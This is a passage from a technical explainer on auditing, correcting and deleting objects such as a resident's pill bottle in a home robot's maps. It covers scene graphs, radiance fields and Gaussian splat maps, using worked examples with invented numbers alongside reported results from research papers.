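These scores may not carry over well to a home. EviSplat's outline had an IoU above 25 percent in 86.5 percent of cases, so about one search in seven failed a loose test on objects that people had marked as visible. The LERF scenes come from a person walking around with a phone, which gives more close views than a robot gets driving past. On ten scanned rooms from ScanNet, EviSplat reached 40 percent for 19 object classes. GaussianDS and EviSplat both score above 97 percent on 3D-OVS, another common test, but Yin and colleagues call that test relatively easy, with at most 30 photographs and 7 objects per scene.

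Some newer methods skip the training loop. *Occam's LGS* (Cheng, Zaech and colleagues, 2024) computes each Gaussian's feature as a weighted average over the photographs and reports a hundredfold speed-up. *ProFuse* (2026) describes a similar method that uses the weights from colour rendering. An auditor who receives a plain splat map and its keyframes could therefore add searchable features to a copy, even if the operator never did.

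### From a phrase to a yes or no

CLIP turns the phrase into an embedding $\mathbf{q}$, which the software compares with the feature $\mathbf{f}$ at each place in the map. The raw similarity is hard to interpret alone, since CLIP may give moderate values to almost anything. Kerr and colleagues therefore compare it with the similarity to a few bland phrases, called negative prompts. They use "object", "things", "stuff" and "texture". With $\mathbf{n}_j$ as the embedding of negative prompt $j$, the score is

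$$s = \min_j \frac{e^{10\,\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{q}}}{e^{10\,\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{q}} + e^{10\,\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{n}_j}}$$

All the vectors have length 1, so each product is a cosine similarity. The fraction is a softmax over two options, which turns two similarities into shares that add up to 1. Taking the minimum means that only the closest negative prompt matters. The software then highlights every place where $s$ exceeds a threshold. A score above 0.5 means that the place is more similar to the search phrase than to any of the negative prompts, not that a bottle is probably there.

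The similarities below are invented:

| Phrase | Bottle | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| "pill bottle" | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| "object" | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| "things" | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| "stuff" | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| "texture" | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| "container" | 0.29 | 0.20 |

With the four usual negative prompts, the closest one to the bottle is "object". The bottle leads it by 0.05, and its score is $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or 0.62. The lamp is closer to "object" than to "pill bottle" and gets $1/(1+e^{0.1})$, or 0.48. At a threshold of 0.5, the search finds the bottle and nothing else. Small changes to the settings give other answers from the same map:

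| Negative prompts | Threshold | Bottle's score | Lamp's score | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual four | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.48 | Bottle |
| The usual four | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.48 | Nothing |
| The usual four without "object" | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.52 | Bottle and lamp |
| The usual four plus "container" | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 | Nothing |

Without the factor of 10, the bottle's lead of 0.05 would give a score of only 0.51, and a threshold of 0.6 would exclude the bottle.

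Real scores vary enough for such choices to decide a case. In one kitchen, the highest score was 0.83 for "blue dish soap" but only 0.60 for "wooden spoon", although the spoon was there. Kerr and colleagues link low scores to abstract phrases and to small objects in clutter with few close-up views. A pill bottle on a nightstand may well score low too. Wording also affects which object is highlighted. A search for "dish soap" mainly highlighted a pump bottle of hand soap, and adding "blue" moved the highlight to the right object.

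Other systems use other rules, and some return a match for any phrase. Yin and colleagues find the object whose average embedding is closest to the phrase, then select the Gaussians that resemble that object. On one scene, this raised the IoU to 59 percent, from 16 percent with the negative-prompt rule. But as in TRACKGRAPH, some object is always closest, so the search returns a match even if the bottle is gone. In its LERF-OVS tests, EviSplat rescales the scores so that the highest in the scene becomes 1, then selects everything above 0.7. The result can be empty only because EviSplat also requires a raw similarity of at least 0.23. An auditor should therefore ask for the raw similarities, the negative prompts and the threshold along with the highlighted picture.

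### Highlighted pixels and the Gaussians behind them

Removing the bottle requires a list of its Gaussians, which a highlighted picture doesn't provide. Moon and colleagues report that LangSplat's IoU fell from 51 to 8 percent when the text search was applied to its Gaussians one by one. Yin and colleagues measured 14 percent in a similar test.

This is probably because the loss is computed only on the blended features at each pixel. Two Gaussians can have features that match nothing on their own but still add up to the right value. A clean highlight in a picture is therefore weak evidence that the search has found the Gaussians that form the bottle. Systems designed to search the Gaussians directly do better, as the table of results shows.

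The highlight can also cover the wrong part of an object. *Language Embedded Radiance Fields for Zero-Shot Task-Oriented Grasping* (2023), which uses LERF to guide a robot's gripper, reports that scores vary within a single object because LERF doesn't group points that belong together. The cap of the bottle might score 0.7 and its base 0.4. An auditor can use the highlight to find the bottle but not to trace its outline.

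A map may also store its features apart from the Gaussians. In *Ilov3Splat* (2026), a grid of learned values and a small network supply each Gaussian's feature. If an operator deletes the bottle's Gaussians but leaves the grid unchanged, the grid may still produce a bottle-like feature for that spot.

### What a text search can miss

A text search can show where a named object is, but it can't list what the map holds. The auditor has to think of the pill bottle before searching for it. Searching for each of 5,000 household nouns would help, but it would return thousands of answers of varying quality, and the map could still contain an item that isn't among those nouns.

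As with a scene graph, an empty result doesn't prove that the bottle is absent. LERF skips any place that appears in fewer than five photographs, because features there tend to be noisy. It would therefore miss a bottle that the robot photographed only three times, even though the bottle's features are in the map. EviSplat discards outlines of 400 pixels or fewer, and with the camera from the earlier examples, the bottle's outline is that small beyond about 2 m. Transparent objects are also difficult to find, because most of the rendering weight goes to whatever is behind them. Yin and colleagues found that all four methods they compared sometimes returned no Gaussians for an object that was in the scene.

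Compression can also make different objects hard to tell apart. CLIP embeddings in these systems have 512 numbers, and both LangSplat and GaussianDS reduce them to 3 with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that shortens a list of numbers and then approximately restores it. This saves a lot of memory, and LangSplat argues that it's reasonable because one scene contains far less variety than the 400 million image-text pairs CLIP was trained on. But a pill bottle and a glue stick could still end up with nearly the same three numbers, and no threshold could then separate them.

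In the GaussianDS tests, compressing the embeddings lost little accuracy on average. On one kitchen scene, the IoU was 61.4 percent with 3 numbers per embedding, 62.8 with 16 and 61.3 with 32. But these are averages over kitchen objects, so the compression could still cause a bad confusion between two particular objects. The auditor can check a pair, such as a pill bottle and a glue stick, by passing their embeddings through the autoencoder and comparing their similarity before and after.

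LangSplat trains a new autoencoder for each scene. If the operator trained it before the bottle arrived, it has never processed anything like the bottle and may decode the bottle's embedding as something more familiar. *Gen-LangSplat* (2025) instead uses one autoencoder, trained on ScanNet, for every scene, so any gaps in ScanNet would affect every home. Either autoencoder belongs in the inventory, because without it nobody can compare the three stored numbers with a phrase.

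The last group of errors comes from CLIP. A search for "not red" returns nearly the same places as a search for "red", so "nightstand without a pill bottle" is a useless query. In Kerr and colleagues' scenes, "sugar packets" highlighted a tea packet in one place and coffee creamer in another, and "kiwis" strongly highlighted plums in a scene with no kiwis. Moon and colleagues warn that their system may inherit errors and biases from the models it builds on. For example, if CLIP learned mostly from pictures of orange American pharmacy bottles, it might miss a white cardboard box of tablets in a European bedroom. Every map with CLIP features, and any auditor who relied on CLIP to check those maps, would then share that weakness. Someone with a different image model could still recognise the box in a rendered picture.

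### Measuring the search before relying on it

Despite these faults, text search lets an auditor find places in a dense map by describing what is there. *Remove360* (Kocour, Benbihi and Sattler, 2025) describes the features as a link between parts of a scene and human language that people can use to find and edit objects. A search for "pill bottle" returns a few candidate positions, and the auditor can render close-ups of each, so a false hit adds only a few extra pictures.

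A missed bottle is more serious, so the auditor should measure how often the search misses objects known to be there. Kerr and colleagues did this with 81 phrases in five scenes. They listed the objects in each scene and used objects from the other scenes as examples of absent ones. A search counted as a "yes" if any visible point scored above a threshold, and they repeated the count for many thresholds.

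An auditor can do the same in the bedroom and the rooms around it. The independent list of objects used to check a scene graph can serve again, with 40 objects that were there when the robot took its photographs and another 40 that were not. The auditor fixes the wording, negative prompts and threshold in advance, so that nobody can adjust them until the bottle disappears. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

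| Threshold | Present objects found | Absent objects "found" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 34 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| 0.65 | 24 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

At the lower threshold, the search finds 85 percent of what is there, and 34 of its 48 hits are correct. At the higher threshold, it finds 60 percent, and 24 of its 27 hits are correct. The lower threshold suits an audit better because the auditor can dismiss false hits by looking at the close-ups.

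The overall rate can be misleading for small objects. Suppose that 12 of the 40 present objects are about the size of the bottle and that the search finds only 5 of them at the lower threshold. The search then returns nothing for 7 of the 12 small objects (58 percent) and for 26 of the 40 absent objects (65 percent). If the auditor initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that the map contained a bottle, an empty result lowers that chance only to 47 percent, since 0.58/(0.58 + 0.65) is 0.47. The test objects should therefore resemble the bottle in size, transparency and how often the robot photographed them.

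Before the operator deletes the bottle, the auditor should also search for it and keep the scores. Kocour and colleagues point out that if a model couldn't recognise an object before its removal, an auditor can't conclude anything from its failure to do so afterwards.

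## Correcting wrong or outdated entries

A correction should change a false entry and leave the rest of the map unchanged. Suppose the robot's software labelled the pill bottle "candle". Suppose also that the resident has pushed the nightstand 60 cm away from the bed, with the bottle and the lamp still on it, so the nightstand's stored position is out of date.

### Editing the graph

In a scene graph, the operator can make both corrections by changing text and numbers:

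| Entry | Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| obj_0147 (bottle) | label | candle | pill bottle |
| obj_0147 | caption | "an orange candle with a white label" | "an orange plastic pill bottle with a white label" |
| obj_0112 (nightstand) | caption | "a small wooden table with a candle" | "a small wooden table with a pill bottle" |
| obj_0112 | position | (2.05, 0.35, 0.29) | (2.65, 0.35, 0.29) |
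| obj_0147 | position | (2.10, 0.45, 0.62) | (2.70, 0.45, 0.62) |
| obj_0115 (lamp) | position | (1.98, 0.33, 0.72) | (2.58, 0.33, 0.72) |
| edge from nightstand to bed | relation | next to | none |

After relabeling the bottle, the auditor also has to correct the two captions that contain the word "candle". If only the nightstand's position is changed, the bottle and the lamp will be left in mid-air, and their "on" edges will contradict their coordinates. All three bounding boxes also have to shift by 60 cm. The "on" and "inside" edges stay as they are, but if the nightstand had gone to another room, each of the three objects would need a new "inside" edge. The auditor should check a recent image before making these changes, because the resident may have removed the bottle before moving the nightstand.

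These edits leave the bottle's embedding unchanged, so a search for "candle" may still find obj_0147. The operator can recompute the embedding from image crops that clearly show a bottle, if the system kept any.

A resident is unlikely to edit database fields. Ray, Arkin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs*, let people make corrections in ordinary language. They store the graph in a database, and a language model translates each request into Cypher, a query language for graphs. For the bottle, the result might be:

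```
MATCH (o:Object {id: 'obj_0147'})
SET   o.label = 'pill bottle'
```

In their demonstration, a user noticed that the graph listed a bag as a bicycle and told the robot what it really was. The software changed the label, and the robot then fetched the bag on request, but this was only one successful correction. Larger tests with GPT-4.1 didn't include corrections. In those tests, the same interface answered 85 percent of questions about a small indoor graph correctly and translated 65 percent of instructions into the right goal. An operator should therefore print the affected node before and after each change. Rotondi and colleagues mention another approach, in which people refine a graph through extended reality, with the map overlaid on their view of the room.

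### Keeping the correction

The next time the robot drives past, the detector may call the bottle a candle again. *Graph2Nav* (2025) describes a typical update, in which the software builds a small graph from each new keyframe and merges it into the main graph, updating existing nodes. The software also checks new labels against objects from earlier keyframes, but if those keyframes contain the same mistake, the check favours "candle".

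A corrected embedding can also drift back under the running average that ConceptGraphs uses. If the correction counts as $n$ detections, it makes up $n/(n+k)$ of the embedding after $k$ new ones. After ten new detections, it still makes up 75 percent if the operator kept the old count of 30, but only 9 percent if the operator reset the count to 1.

The operator can prevent this by *pinning* the corrected field, which forbids the mapping software from overwriting it. A rule in OGScene3D, by Zhu and colleagues, could serve as a starting point. The system re-evaluates only uncertain nodes when new observations arrive, so marking the bottle's label as certain might protect it. The pin should cover the label but not the position, because the position changes when someone moves the bottle.

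Each correction also needs a log entry:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Entry and field | obj_0147, label |
| Old and new value | "candle", "pill bottle" |
| Time and person | 7 October 2026, 10:05, auditor |
| Evidence | keyframe 8812 |
| Pin | stays until a person releases it |

The old value lets the operator undo the change. The evidence lets someone else judge whether it was right.

A labelled map needs similar edits. The operator changes the category of every point with object number 147 and adds 0.60 to the $x$ coordinate of every point on the nightstand, the bottle and the lamp. The map may then have a gap where the nightstand used to be, because the camera never saw the wall and floor behind it.

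### Why a radiance field forgets

A plain radiance field has no label to correct. If it also stores image-text features, the operator can replace the bottle's training targets and retrain those features. Correcting the nightstand's position also requires further training, on new photographs, because the field doesn't store that position as a number the operator could edit.

Training on new photographs can damage parts of the room that they don't show. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*, and it happens because many places share the same weights. Take a model with only two weights, both 0.4, that computes brightness as follows:

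- wardrobe: $w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 = 0.60$
- nightstand's old place: $0.5\,w_1 + w_2 = 0.60$

The wardrobe's value is correct, but the nightstand's old place is now a dark patch of wall with a brightness of 0.20. If the software trains only on new pictures of that patch, gradient descent ends at weights of 0.24 and 0.08. These weights give the right brightness for the patch but lower the wardrobe's to 0.28, even though the wardrobe hasn't changed. If the software also trains on an old picture of the wardrobe, it can find weights of about 0.67 and −0.13, which are right for both.

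*Replay* means training on stored images along with new ones. *iMAP* (2021), an early system that used one network as the whole map of a room, replayed selected keyframes to avoid forgetting. *Continual Neural Mapping* (2021) showed that without replay, as the camera moved on, the network gradually lost the shapes it had learned earlier. Replaying data from a fixed-size buffer preserved them.

Later maps reduce the problem by storing some values locally, in a grid or at points. But *Learn to Memorize and to Forget* (2024) points out that these maps still use one shared network to interpret the local values, and it can forget. *Tile and Slide* (2025) demonstrates this with satellite images by training a radiance field on one quarter of an area at a time. Each round of training damaged the quarters learned before.

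*LAPS* (2026) notes that many recent systems still rely on replay, and that over a long route they must either store more and more data or discard old observations. This gives an operator a reason besides better labels to keep keyframes of a bedroom.

### When old keyframes contradict the room

Replay relies on the old images still being accurate. After the nightstand moves, they show it in its old position, and training on them can put it back there in the map.

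In *TACO*, Zhou, Zhao and Mehr (2026) tested this by moving a yellow stool across a real room. They used Co-SLAM, a neural map that stores the distance to the nearest surface instead of density. With replay, the map showed the stool in both its old and new places. MAS, which avoids replay by penalising changes to important weights, limited the correction so much that the surfaces around the stool came out torn.

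Their own method, TACO, keeps an earlier snapshot of the weights instead of old images. It estimates the importance of each weight from how much the rendered colours and depths change when the weight changes. For each weight, it then computes a target

$$z = \frac{u_{\text{now}}\,\theta_{\text{now}} + u_{\text{old}}\,\theta_{\text{old}}}{u_{\text{now}} + u_{\text{old}}}$$

where $\theta$ is the weight's value and $u$ its importance. If a weight was 0.8 with importance 3 and is now 0.4 with importance 1, the target is 0.7. Training pulls the weight towards this target while also fitting the new images. Weights that mattered little in the old map can change freely.

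In the stool test, TACO's map showed the stool only in its new place. In simulated rooms where furniture moved, TACO scored 78 out of 100 on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, compared with 73 for MAS. Zhou and colleagues give no such score for replay in those rooms, so the evidence that TACO handles moved objects better than replay comes from pictures. TACO used 1.9 GB of working memory, compared with 4.2 GB for full replay, but its colours were less consistent in a large static building. The snapshot is also a complete old map that still shows the nightstand in its old place.

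Another option is to keep the old images and ignore the parts that are out of date. Yugay, Kersten and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Mapping for Evolving Scenes*, compared three ways of handling old keyframes in a splat map of a computer-generated indoor scene:

| Treatment of old keyframes | PSNR (higher is better) | Average depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Use them all unchanged | 23.57 | 6.7 cm |
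| Drop every keyframe with outdated content | 13.72 | 764.4 cm |
| Mask only the outdated areas | 24.55 | 6.9 cm |

Dropping whole keyframes gave very poor results because they also held the only good views of walls and furniture that hadn't moved. Using all the keyframes without masks scored almost as well as masking, but its pictures had visible artefacts where objects had moved. The score hides these errors because most pixels show unchanged background. For the bedroom, the operator should therefore mask the nightstand's old place in each keyframe, along with any part of its new place that older images show as empty.

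### Moving, adding and pruning Gaussians

In a splat map, the operator can move the nightstand directly, provided that somebody has worked out which Gaussians belong to it. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CubifyGS*, place an object by changing the centre and covariance of each of its Gaussians:

$$\mu' = R\mu + t, \qquad \Sigma' = R\,\Sigma\,R^{T}$$

Here $R$ is a rotation and $t$ is a shift. If the nightstand slides 60 cm without turning, $R$ changes nothing, and the Gaussian on the side of the bottle moves from (2.121, 0.452, 0.631) to (2.721, 0.452, 0.631). This step needs no training.

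Moving the nightstand may leave holes in the wall and floor where it stood, and the moved Gaussians still have colours from the old lighting. Ren and colleagues' software therefore trains with extra weight on the affected region and normal weight on the rest of the room, to keep the rest stable.

The software detects that an object has gone by comparing depth readings with the object's bounding box. Suppose the bottle's box extends from 1.48 m to 1.53 m from the camera. A reading of 2.00 m means that the camera saw through the place where the bottle should be. A reading shorter than 1.48 m only shows that something blocked the view. After enough readings from beyond the box, the software prunes every Gaussian inside it. A depth camera sometimes measures the wall through half-transparent plastic, so this test might remove a bottle that is still there.

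On a computer-generated bedroom with 23 objects, six of which changed, the method reached a PSNR of 23.5 in the changed areas during the ten seconds after each change. The best ordinary splat map reached 15.9. All the methods were given the true camera positions, which a robot in a home wouldn't have. Even under a loose test of position, the software found only 72 percent of the bedroom's objects, and it can't move an object in the map that it hasn't found.

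Yugay and colleagues add Gaussians for new objects where the camera measures a surface in front of the mapped one, or where the map is empty or has the wrong colour. Their software removes old Gaussians only where the camera measures a surface behind the mapped one and the colour clearly differs. It then uses object outlines from earlier keyframes to remove the whole object, even if the current image shows only part of it.

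### GaussianUpdate

An ordinary splat map can also adapt to new photographs by training alone, but it may never fully remove an object that has gone. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Update*, present a system called GaussianUpdate that learns which Gaussians to remove. It works in three stages:

1. It learns changes in lighting, using only areas where the objects are the same as before. To find them, it renders the old map from each new camera position and compares the object outlines in the two images.
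2. It adds Gaussians for new objects and learns a removal factor $m$ for each old Gaussian.
3. It refines the lighting model and the new Gaussians together to repair artefacts around the removed objects.

During the second stage, the software multiplies the opacity of each old Gaussian by

$$\psi(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1000m}}$$

The curve is so steep that it works almost like a switch. For the bottle's Gaussian with opacity 0.90, $m = 0.005$ leaves an opacity of 0.89, and $m = -0.005$ reduces it to 0.006. An extra term in the loss pushes $\psi(m)$ towards 0 or 1. Gaussians with $\psi(m)$ below 0.01 become candidates for removal. The software ignores isolated candidates as probable mistakes, draws a box around each remaining cluster, and prunes every Gaussian inside. Pruning a box around the nightstand's old place could therefore remove some of the wall as well.

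Zeng and colleagues tested the system on ten real indoor and outdoor scenes that changed over time:

| Version | PSNR |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 26.55 |
| Without the mask for unchanged areas | 26.18 |
| Without the added points for new objects | 25.96 |
| Without removal factors | 25.87 |

Without removal factors, the map kept objects that were no longer in the scene. The drop of 0.68 corresponds to about 17 percent more squared error over the whole image. This understates the failure because such an object usually covers few pixels. An auditor who saw only the average score could miss a nightstand that the map still showed in its old place.

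GaussianUpdate also avoids forgetting without storing old photographs. It saves the old camera positions, renders the previous map from them, and trains on those renderings. After three updates, the score for the first version of each scene had fallen only from 26.92 to 26.84. In the kitchen scene, PSNR was 28.0 with either the renderings or the real old photographs, and 16.4 with neither. Splat maps can therefore forget badly too, even though each Gaussian has its own parameters. Deleting the keyframes doesn't remove old views from such a system, because it can render them again.

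The software also keeps the pruned Gaussians, marking them as inactive in what Zeng and colleagues call a visibility pool, so that people can view the room as it was earlier. This is useful for undoing a mistaken correction, but the bottle's shape and colours stay in storage.

### DynamicGSG

If a robot has both a scene graph and a splat map, correcting only one makes them inconsistent. *DynamicGSG* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) updates the two together. Each Gaussian stores its object's ID, so the software can render one object at a time and compare the rendering with the same area of the current camera image. If the structural similarity (SSIM) between the rendering and the image falls below 0.15, the software treats the object as moved or replaced by another. It removes the object's Gaussians and node, then adds any new objects the detector finds.

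Ge and colleagues made 80 changes by hand in 30 laboratory scenes. One change was moving a table with the books and bottle on it, much like moving the nightstand.

| Change | Handled correctly | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Object disappeared | 27 of 30 | 90% |
| Object moved | 25 of 30 | 83% |
| New object appeared | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| All changes | 71 of 80 | 89% |

Moved objects were the hardest, probably because the software has to remove the old entry and create a correct new one. With only 30 trials, the true success rate for moved objects could be anywhere from about 66 to 93 percent. The results also don't include how often the software removed entries for unchanged objects, which an auditor would need to know. The low threshold may prevent many such errors, but it could also make the software miss a small change, such as one orange bottle replacing another of the same shape.

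Removing a piece of furniture from the graph also removes the nodes of everything on it. When the nightstand moves, the bottle's node disappears and the detector has to find the bottle again. If it labels the bottle a candle, the manual correction is lost, and a pin on obj_0147 can't help because that node no longer exists. The operator would need to store the correction outside the graph and apply it to the new node after checking that it represents the same bottle.

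After any change, DynamicGSG also clears its list of keyframes. This keeps old images from restoring the nightstand, but Yugay and colleagues' results suggest that it could degrade the rest of the map until the robot has taken enough new ones. Ge and colleagues don't report testing for this effect.

### Comparing and undoing the edits

The table compares the four map types for the nightstand's move. The counts of points and Gaussians are invented, and the weight count comes from the original NeRF.

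| | Scene graph | Labelled map | Radiance field | Splat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the edit | 9 coordinates and one edge | One coordinate for each of 1,500 points | Up to 1.2 million weights | One coordinate for each of 10,000 Gaussians, then local training |
| Side effects | Captions or edges elsewhere may become false | Gaps in the wall and floor | Any part of the room may change | Holes, wrong lighting, and changes to nearby surfaces |
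| Undoing it | Restore the logged values | Restore the logged coordinates | Load a saved copy of the weights | Reverse the move and load a saved copy of the retrained region |
| Readable difference | Yes, except for embeddings | Yes, as a plot of the changed points | Only in rendered pictures | Partly as a list of positions, but mainly in pictures |

Loading old weights into a radiance field also reverses every later correction, because nobody can isolate the weights for the nightstand. The operator would then have to redo the later changes from the log.

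For a dense map, the auditor can render the same views before and after the correction and subtract one image from the other. The images should differ only around the nightstand's old and new positions. A difference on the wardrobe means the training changed more than it should have. GaussianUpdate makes this check easier by plotting added Gaussians in green and removed ones in red.

Such comparisons require a copy of the earlier map. *CL-Splats* (2025) describes a splat system that can store and recover previous states. *Gaussian Episodic Memory for Long-Term Spatiotemporal Reasoning* describes a memory that spans several visits, so a user can keep the viewpoint fixed and change only the time. It contrasts this with GS-LTS, which keeps the map current but discards its history. Yugay and colleagues' system also keeps only the final state, so its operator would have to save a copy before each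 correction. If the resident later asks for the bottle to be deleted, the request also covers those copies and the old values in the change log.

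## Deleting one object from each kind of map

Deleting the pill bottle from a scene graph takes a few database commands and a search through the remaining text. In a splat map, the operator first has to work out which Gaussians form the bottle. A radiance field usually needs complete retraining.

Before deleting the bottle from the map, the operator should ask whether it is still on the nightstand, because if it is, the robot would map it again on its next drive. A rule can prevent this without storing a description of the bottle, by making the mapping software ignore everything within a small box-shaped region on the nightstand. The operator should also pause map updates first, or the software may restore the bottle from a buffered image during the deletion.

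### The node and the records that mention it

If the graph is in a database that uses Cypher, this command removes the bottle's nodes and their edges:

```
MATCH (o:Object)
WHERE o.id IN ['obj_0147', 'obj_0163']
DETACH DELETE o
```

The second node, the supposed glue stick 2 cm from the bottle, is probably a duplicate record of the bottle. Deleting each node also deletes its label, position and caption, but image crops are usually separate files, and a search index may hold another copy of the embedding. The operator should delete the crops and any indexed copy before the node, because the node contains the links to them.

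Other records may still describe the bottle:

| Record | Content | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nightstand's caption | "a small wooden table with a pill bottle" | Remove the last four words |
| Bedroom summary | "a bed, a wardrobe and a nightstand with medicine" | Remove the last two words |
| Nightstand's embedding | Average of 30 views, 12 of which show the bottle | Average the other 18 |
| Task history | "fetched pill bottle" | Delete the entry |
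| Outlines in keyframes | The bottle's shape in each image | Delete the outlines |

A search for "bottle" would miss the bedroom summary, so the search terms should include "medicine", "tablets", the name of the drug and anything else printed on the label. Editing the captions by hand is safer than generating new ones, because a captioning model given the same crops will probably mention the bottle again.

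The nightstand's embedding is harder to repair because nobody can read it. If the stored embedding $\mathbf{f}$ is a plain average of $n$ views, and the system also kept the embeddings $\mathbf{f}_b$ of the $k$ views that show the bottle, the operator can subtract them:

$$\mathbf{f}' = \frac{n\,\mathbf{f} - \sum_b \mathbf{f}_b}{n-k}$$

With $n = 30$ and $k = 12$, this gives the average of the other 18 views. If the system kept only the running average, the operator has to recompute the 18-view average from image crops. Even then, the graph may differ from one built without the bottle, because the bottle may have affected which detections the software merged.

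This kind of deletion has worked well in image recognition. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (2024) describes a classifier that looks up stored examples, so deleting an example removes its influence without retraining. Deletion doesn't remove all of that influence if the developers also trained the embedding model on the example. A robot company that uses a standard CLIP model avoids this problem. If the company has trained its own object detector on customers' keyframes, the detector's weights may also contain information about the bottle.

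### The points and mesh underneath

Deleting the bottle's node from a scene graph can leave the bottle's shape in the geometry the node pointed to. In a labelled map, the operator deletes every point with object number 147 and the few nearby points that the software mislabelled "vase". Relabelling all these points as "nightstand" would leave a bottle-shaped bump.

The tabletop then has a round gap about 5 cm wide, because the camera never saw the wood under the bottle. The operator can close it with a flat patch and mark the patch as filled in. If the system computes its mesh from a grid that stores the distance to the nearest surface, the operator has to edit the grid too, or the bottle will return when the software next recomputes the mesh.

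### Choosing Gaussians by vote

In a splat map without object numbers, the operator usually starts selecting the bottle with masks, which mark its pixels in each view. A text search or a click can produce the first mask, and a segmentation model then outlines the bottle in the other views. These views can be renderings of the map, so the operator may not need the robot's photographs.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SAGD*, whose published code has the name SAGS, project the centre of each Gaussian into every view and count how often it lands inside the mask:

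$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_{ij}$$

$L_{ij}$ is 1 if the centre of Gaussian $i$ is inside the mask in view $j$, and 0 otherwise. By default, the software selects Gaussian $i$ if its share $s_i$ exceeds 0.7.

This rule needs care with a robot's images. If the bottle appears in only 30 of 200 keyframes, no Gaussian can score above 0.15, so the operator has to leave out the views that don't show it. Objects in front of the bottle also lower the score. *VCAR* (2026) addresses this by counting only the views in which a Gaussian is visible. Suppose that 20 views include the bottle's position but the lamp hides the bottle in eight of them:

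| Gaussian | Centre inside mask | Share of all 20 views | Views where visible | Inside mask when visible | Share of visible views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of bottle | 12 | 0.60 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Wall behind bottle | 5 | 0.25 | 11 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Inside the cap | 12 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | No vote |

At a cut-off of 0.7, the vote over all views selects none of these Gaussians. The vote over visible views correctly selects the front of the bottle and not the wall, but it can't classify the Gaussian inside the cap.

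A looser rule, which removes a Gaussian if its centre lies inside the mask in any view, would remove the cap, but in the bedroom it would also remove the wall behind the bottle. Ni, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *CoGeo-GS*. When they removed several objects at once, it gave a PSNR of 26.9 in the edited areas, compared with 28.9 when they gave each Gaussian an identity learned from the masks.

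Voting by centre also ignores a Gaussian's size, and a single Gaussian may cover both the edge of the bottle and part of the nightstand. Hu and colleagues split such a Gaussian where the mask's edge crosses its long axis. If the axis is 8 mm long and 6 mm of it lies inside the mask, the inner piece becomes 6 mm long and its centre moves 1 mm towards the bottle. Their software keeps this piece and discards the rest, because it is meant to extract objects cleanly. To delete the bottle, the operator instead needs to keep the 2 mm piece on the nightstand, with its centre moved 3 mm away from the bottle. This piece keeps the original colour, so it may still be partly orange.

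### Neighbours, learned selection and convex hulls

Jain, Mirzaei and Gilitschenski (2024), in *GaussianCut*, use the rendering weights for the vote. They add up each Gaussian's contribution to all pixels and compute the share inside the masks:

$$w_g = \frac{\sum_j \sum_{p \in M_j} T_g(p)\,\alpha_g(p)}{\sum_j \sum_{p \in I_j} T_g(p)\,\alpha_g(p)}$$

$M_j$ is the set of masked pixels in view $j$, and $I_j$ is the set of all pixels in that view. Views in which something blocks the Gaussian hardly affect the result, because the Gaussian's weight there is close to zero.

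The software then uses neighbouring Gaussians to settle doubtful cases. It links each Gaussian to its 10 nearest neighbours and makes the link stronger if the two are close together and similar in colour. It also links each Gaussian to two extra points that represent the object and the background, with strengths based on $w_g$ and $1-w_g$. The *graph cut* algorithm then separates the object from the background by cutting the set of links with the lowest total strength.

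For example, a white Gaussian on the pharmacy label might have $w_g = 0.45$ because some masks left out the label. Suppose eight of its neighbours belong to the bottle and two to the nightstand, and each link to a neighbour has a strength of 0.5. Assigning the Gaussian to the background would cut links with a total strength of 0.45 + 8 × 0.5 = 4.45. Assigning it to the bottle would cut 0.55 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.55. The second total is smaller, so the software selects the Gaussian for deletion. The full method also compares the Gaussian with groups that clearly belong to the bottle or the background.

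On one benchmark's seven scenes, the object selections had an IoU of 92.5 percent. Applying a simple cut-off to the same weights gave 91.2 percent, so most of the accuracy came from the weighted vote. SAGD scored 72.1 percent on these scenes but 89.7 percent on another set, where GaussianCut scored 92.9 percent.

Jain and colleagues set the simple cut-off to 0.9 for scenes photographed from one side and 0.3 for scenes photographed all the way round, so no single value, such as 0.7, suits every camera path. Their position setting may also need adjusting. The published formula gives two Gaussians 5 cm apart in a map measured in metres a position similarity of 0.9998, so only colour would do much to distinguish close neighbours.

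The method can recover only part of an object if the masks are badly wrong. The IoU measures the object's outline in pictures, so it doesn't show whether the software found every Gaussian inside the bottle.

*AuraFusion360* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) learns which Gaussians to remove while fitting the map. It trains each Gaussian with an additional mask attribute, which works like a confidence that the Gaussian belongs to the object to remove. This requires masks during training, but a resident may ask for a deletion months after the map is fitted. The operator would then have to train the attribute separately, perhaps with the rest of the map fixed.

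The hidden inside of an object also causes trouble for learned selection. In *Gaussian Grouping* (2023), identity features trained on masks alone grouped the Gaussians inside a bear statue poorly because the outer Gaussians hid them from the cameras. The method therefore also trains each Gaussian to have an identity similar to its five nearest neighbours.

When the software deletes an object for inpainting, it also removes every Gaussian inside the *convex hull* of the selected ones, the smallest shape without dents that encloses them all. A pill bottle has almost no dents, so its hull fits it closely and includes the inside of the cap. But if the selection contains one stray Gaussian on a lamp 20 cm away, the hull extends to the lamp, and the software may delete part of the lamp too. The operator should remove isolated Gaussians from the selection before computing the hull.

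### What one leftover Gaussian does

Suppose the software misses one orange Gaussian in front of the bedroom wall. Its stored opacity is 0.90, but the pixel lies near its edge, where its strength has fallen to 0.11, so its effective opacity is about 0.1. With nothing in front of it, the Gaussian has a weight of 0.1 and the wall has a weight of 0.9:

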